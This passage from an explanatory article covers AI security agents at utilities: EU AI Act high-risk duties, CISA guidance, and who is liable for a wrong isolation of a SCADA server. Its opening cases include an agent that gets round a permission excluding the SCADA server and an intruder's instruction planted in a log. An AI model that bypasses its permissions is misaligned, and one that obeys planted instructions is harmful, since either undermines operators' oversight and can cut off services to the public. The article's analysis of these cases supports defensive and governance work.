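- The permission excludes the SCADA server, and the agent found a way round the restriction. This is a control incident.
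- An intruder planted an instruction in a log. The agencies count such an action as instructed, so the planted text would make this primarily an attack on the agent.
- The permission allows the isolation, but the alarm was false. The agent did what it was allowed to do, and the fault lies in the detection or in the permission.

The operators' screens go blank in all three cases, but each case needs a different fix. The first needs a stronger technical barrier, the second needs better protection of the agent's input, and the third needs a conversation with whoever signed the authorisation.

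### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Whether a response agent belongs on that list depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's definition includes a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. On its own, that definition could cover an agent that can cut a pump off from its tank-level reading. But according to recital 55, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The recital's examples of safety components include systems that monitor water pressure.

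A product that only finds intruders and closes their connections should therefore avoid the high-risk duties on this ground. The position is less clear if the product also stops a pump when a tank is about to overflow, because its purpose is then no longer solely cybersecurity. A separate veto that keeps an agent from pushing tank levels past their limits, as in BALLAST, might also count as a safety component. Adding the safeguard could then, oddly, bring more legal duties than leaving it out.

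Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but aren't binding on their own, so a court could still decide that a response agent is a safety component. A utility that relies on the exemption should at least check how the vendor describes the product's purpose.

For a high-risk system, the Act would require a design that people can effectively oversee, including a way to interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. It wouldn't require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop can satisfy it. The "safe state" requirement is difficult for a response agent, because halting with a block in force may leave the process without a reading.

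These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the list that includes critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery.

### Who answers for a wrong action

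Of the texts discussed here, only the EU AI Act is legally binding. CISA and its partners write that all actions under their AI principles are voluntary. The joint isolation guidance often uses "must", but according to its disclaimer this means best practice, and operators should consult their own country's law for their obligations.

Official advice can still matter legally, because courts often consider it when they judge negligence. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, though they have some interest in the prediction because they advise clients on such questions. If courts treated the principles on AI in OT the same way, a utility that let a language model isolate its SCADA server without human approval would have a hard time defending that choice.

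None of the agencies says who is responsible when a permitted action turns out to be wrong. If a faulty rule causes the software to cut off the SCADA server and part of the town has no water for six hours, customers and any regulator will turn to the utility. Inside the utility, the operations manager answers for the permission if the action was within it. If the action went beyond the permission, the utility may have a claim against the vendor or the contractor who configured the software, depending on the contract. If the action was on by default and nobody at the utility knew, the managers will have to explain why they never checked the settings.

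Requiring human approval can make the assignment of responsibility less fair. An engineer woken at two in the morning who approves an action after reading a model's confidently worded summary has formally made the decision, which makes it convenient for everyone else to blame that engineer. The agencies' principles state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but they also call for clear roles among all those who develop, deploy and operate the system, so that responsibility doesn't fall on whoever happened to be on duty.

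The US agencies and their allies returned to the subject in guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists accountability among the guidance's five kinds of risk. The recommended remedies include explicit accountability, human oversight and step-by-step introduction of agents.

Contracts can settle part of this beforehand. CISA and its partners advise operators to require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off. The lawyers add terms on cooperation after an incident and on who compensates whom. A small water utility won't get Microsoft to rewrite its standard terms. It may have more success with the local contractor who sets up the software, and it can refuse to enable any action whose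 consequences it couldn't accept.

The agencies also recommend logging an AI system's decisions under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Without a separate identity, the log of that night might show only that an administrator's account isolated the server at 2:06. The utility would have to work out whether the software, the contractor or an intruder had used the account.
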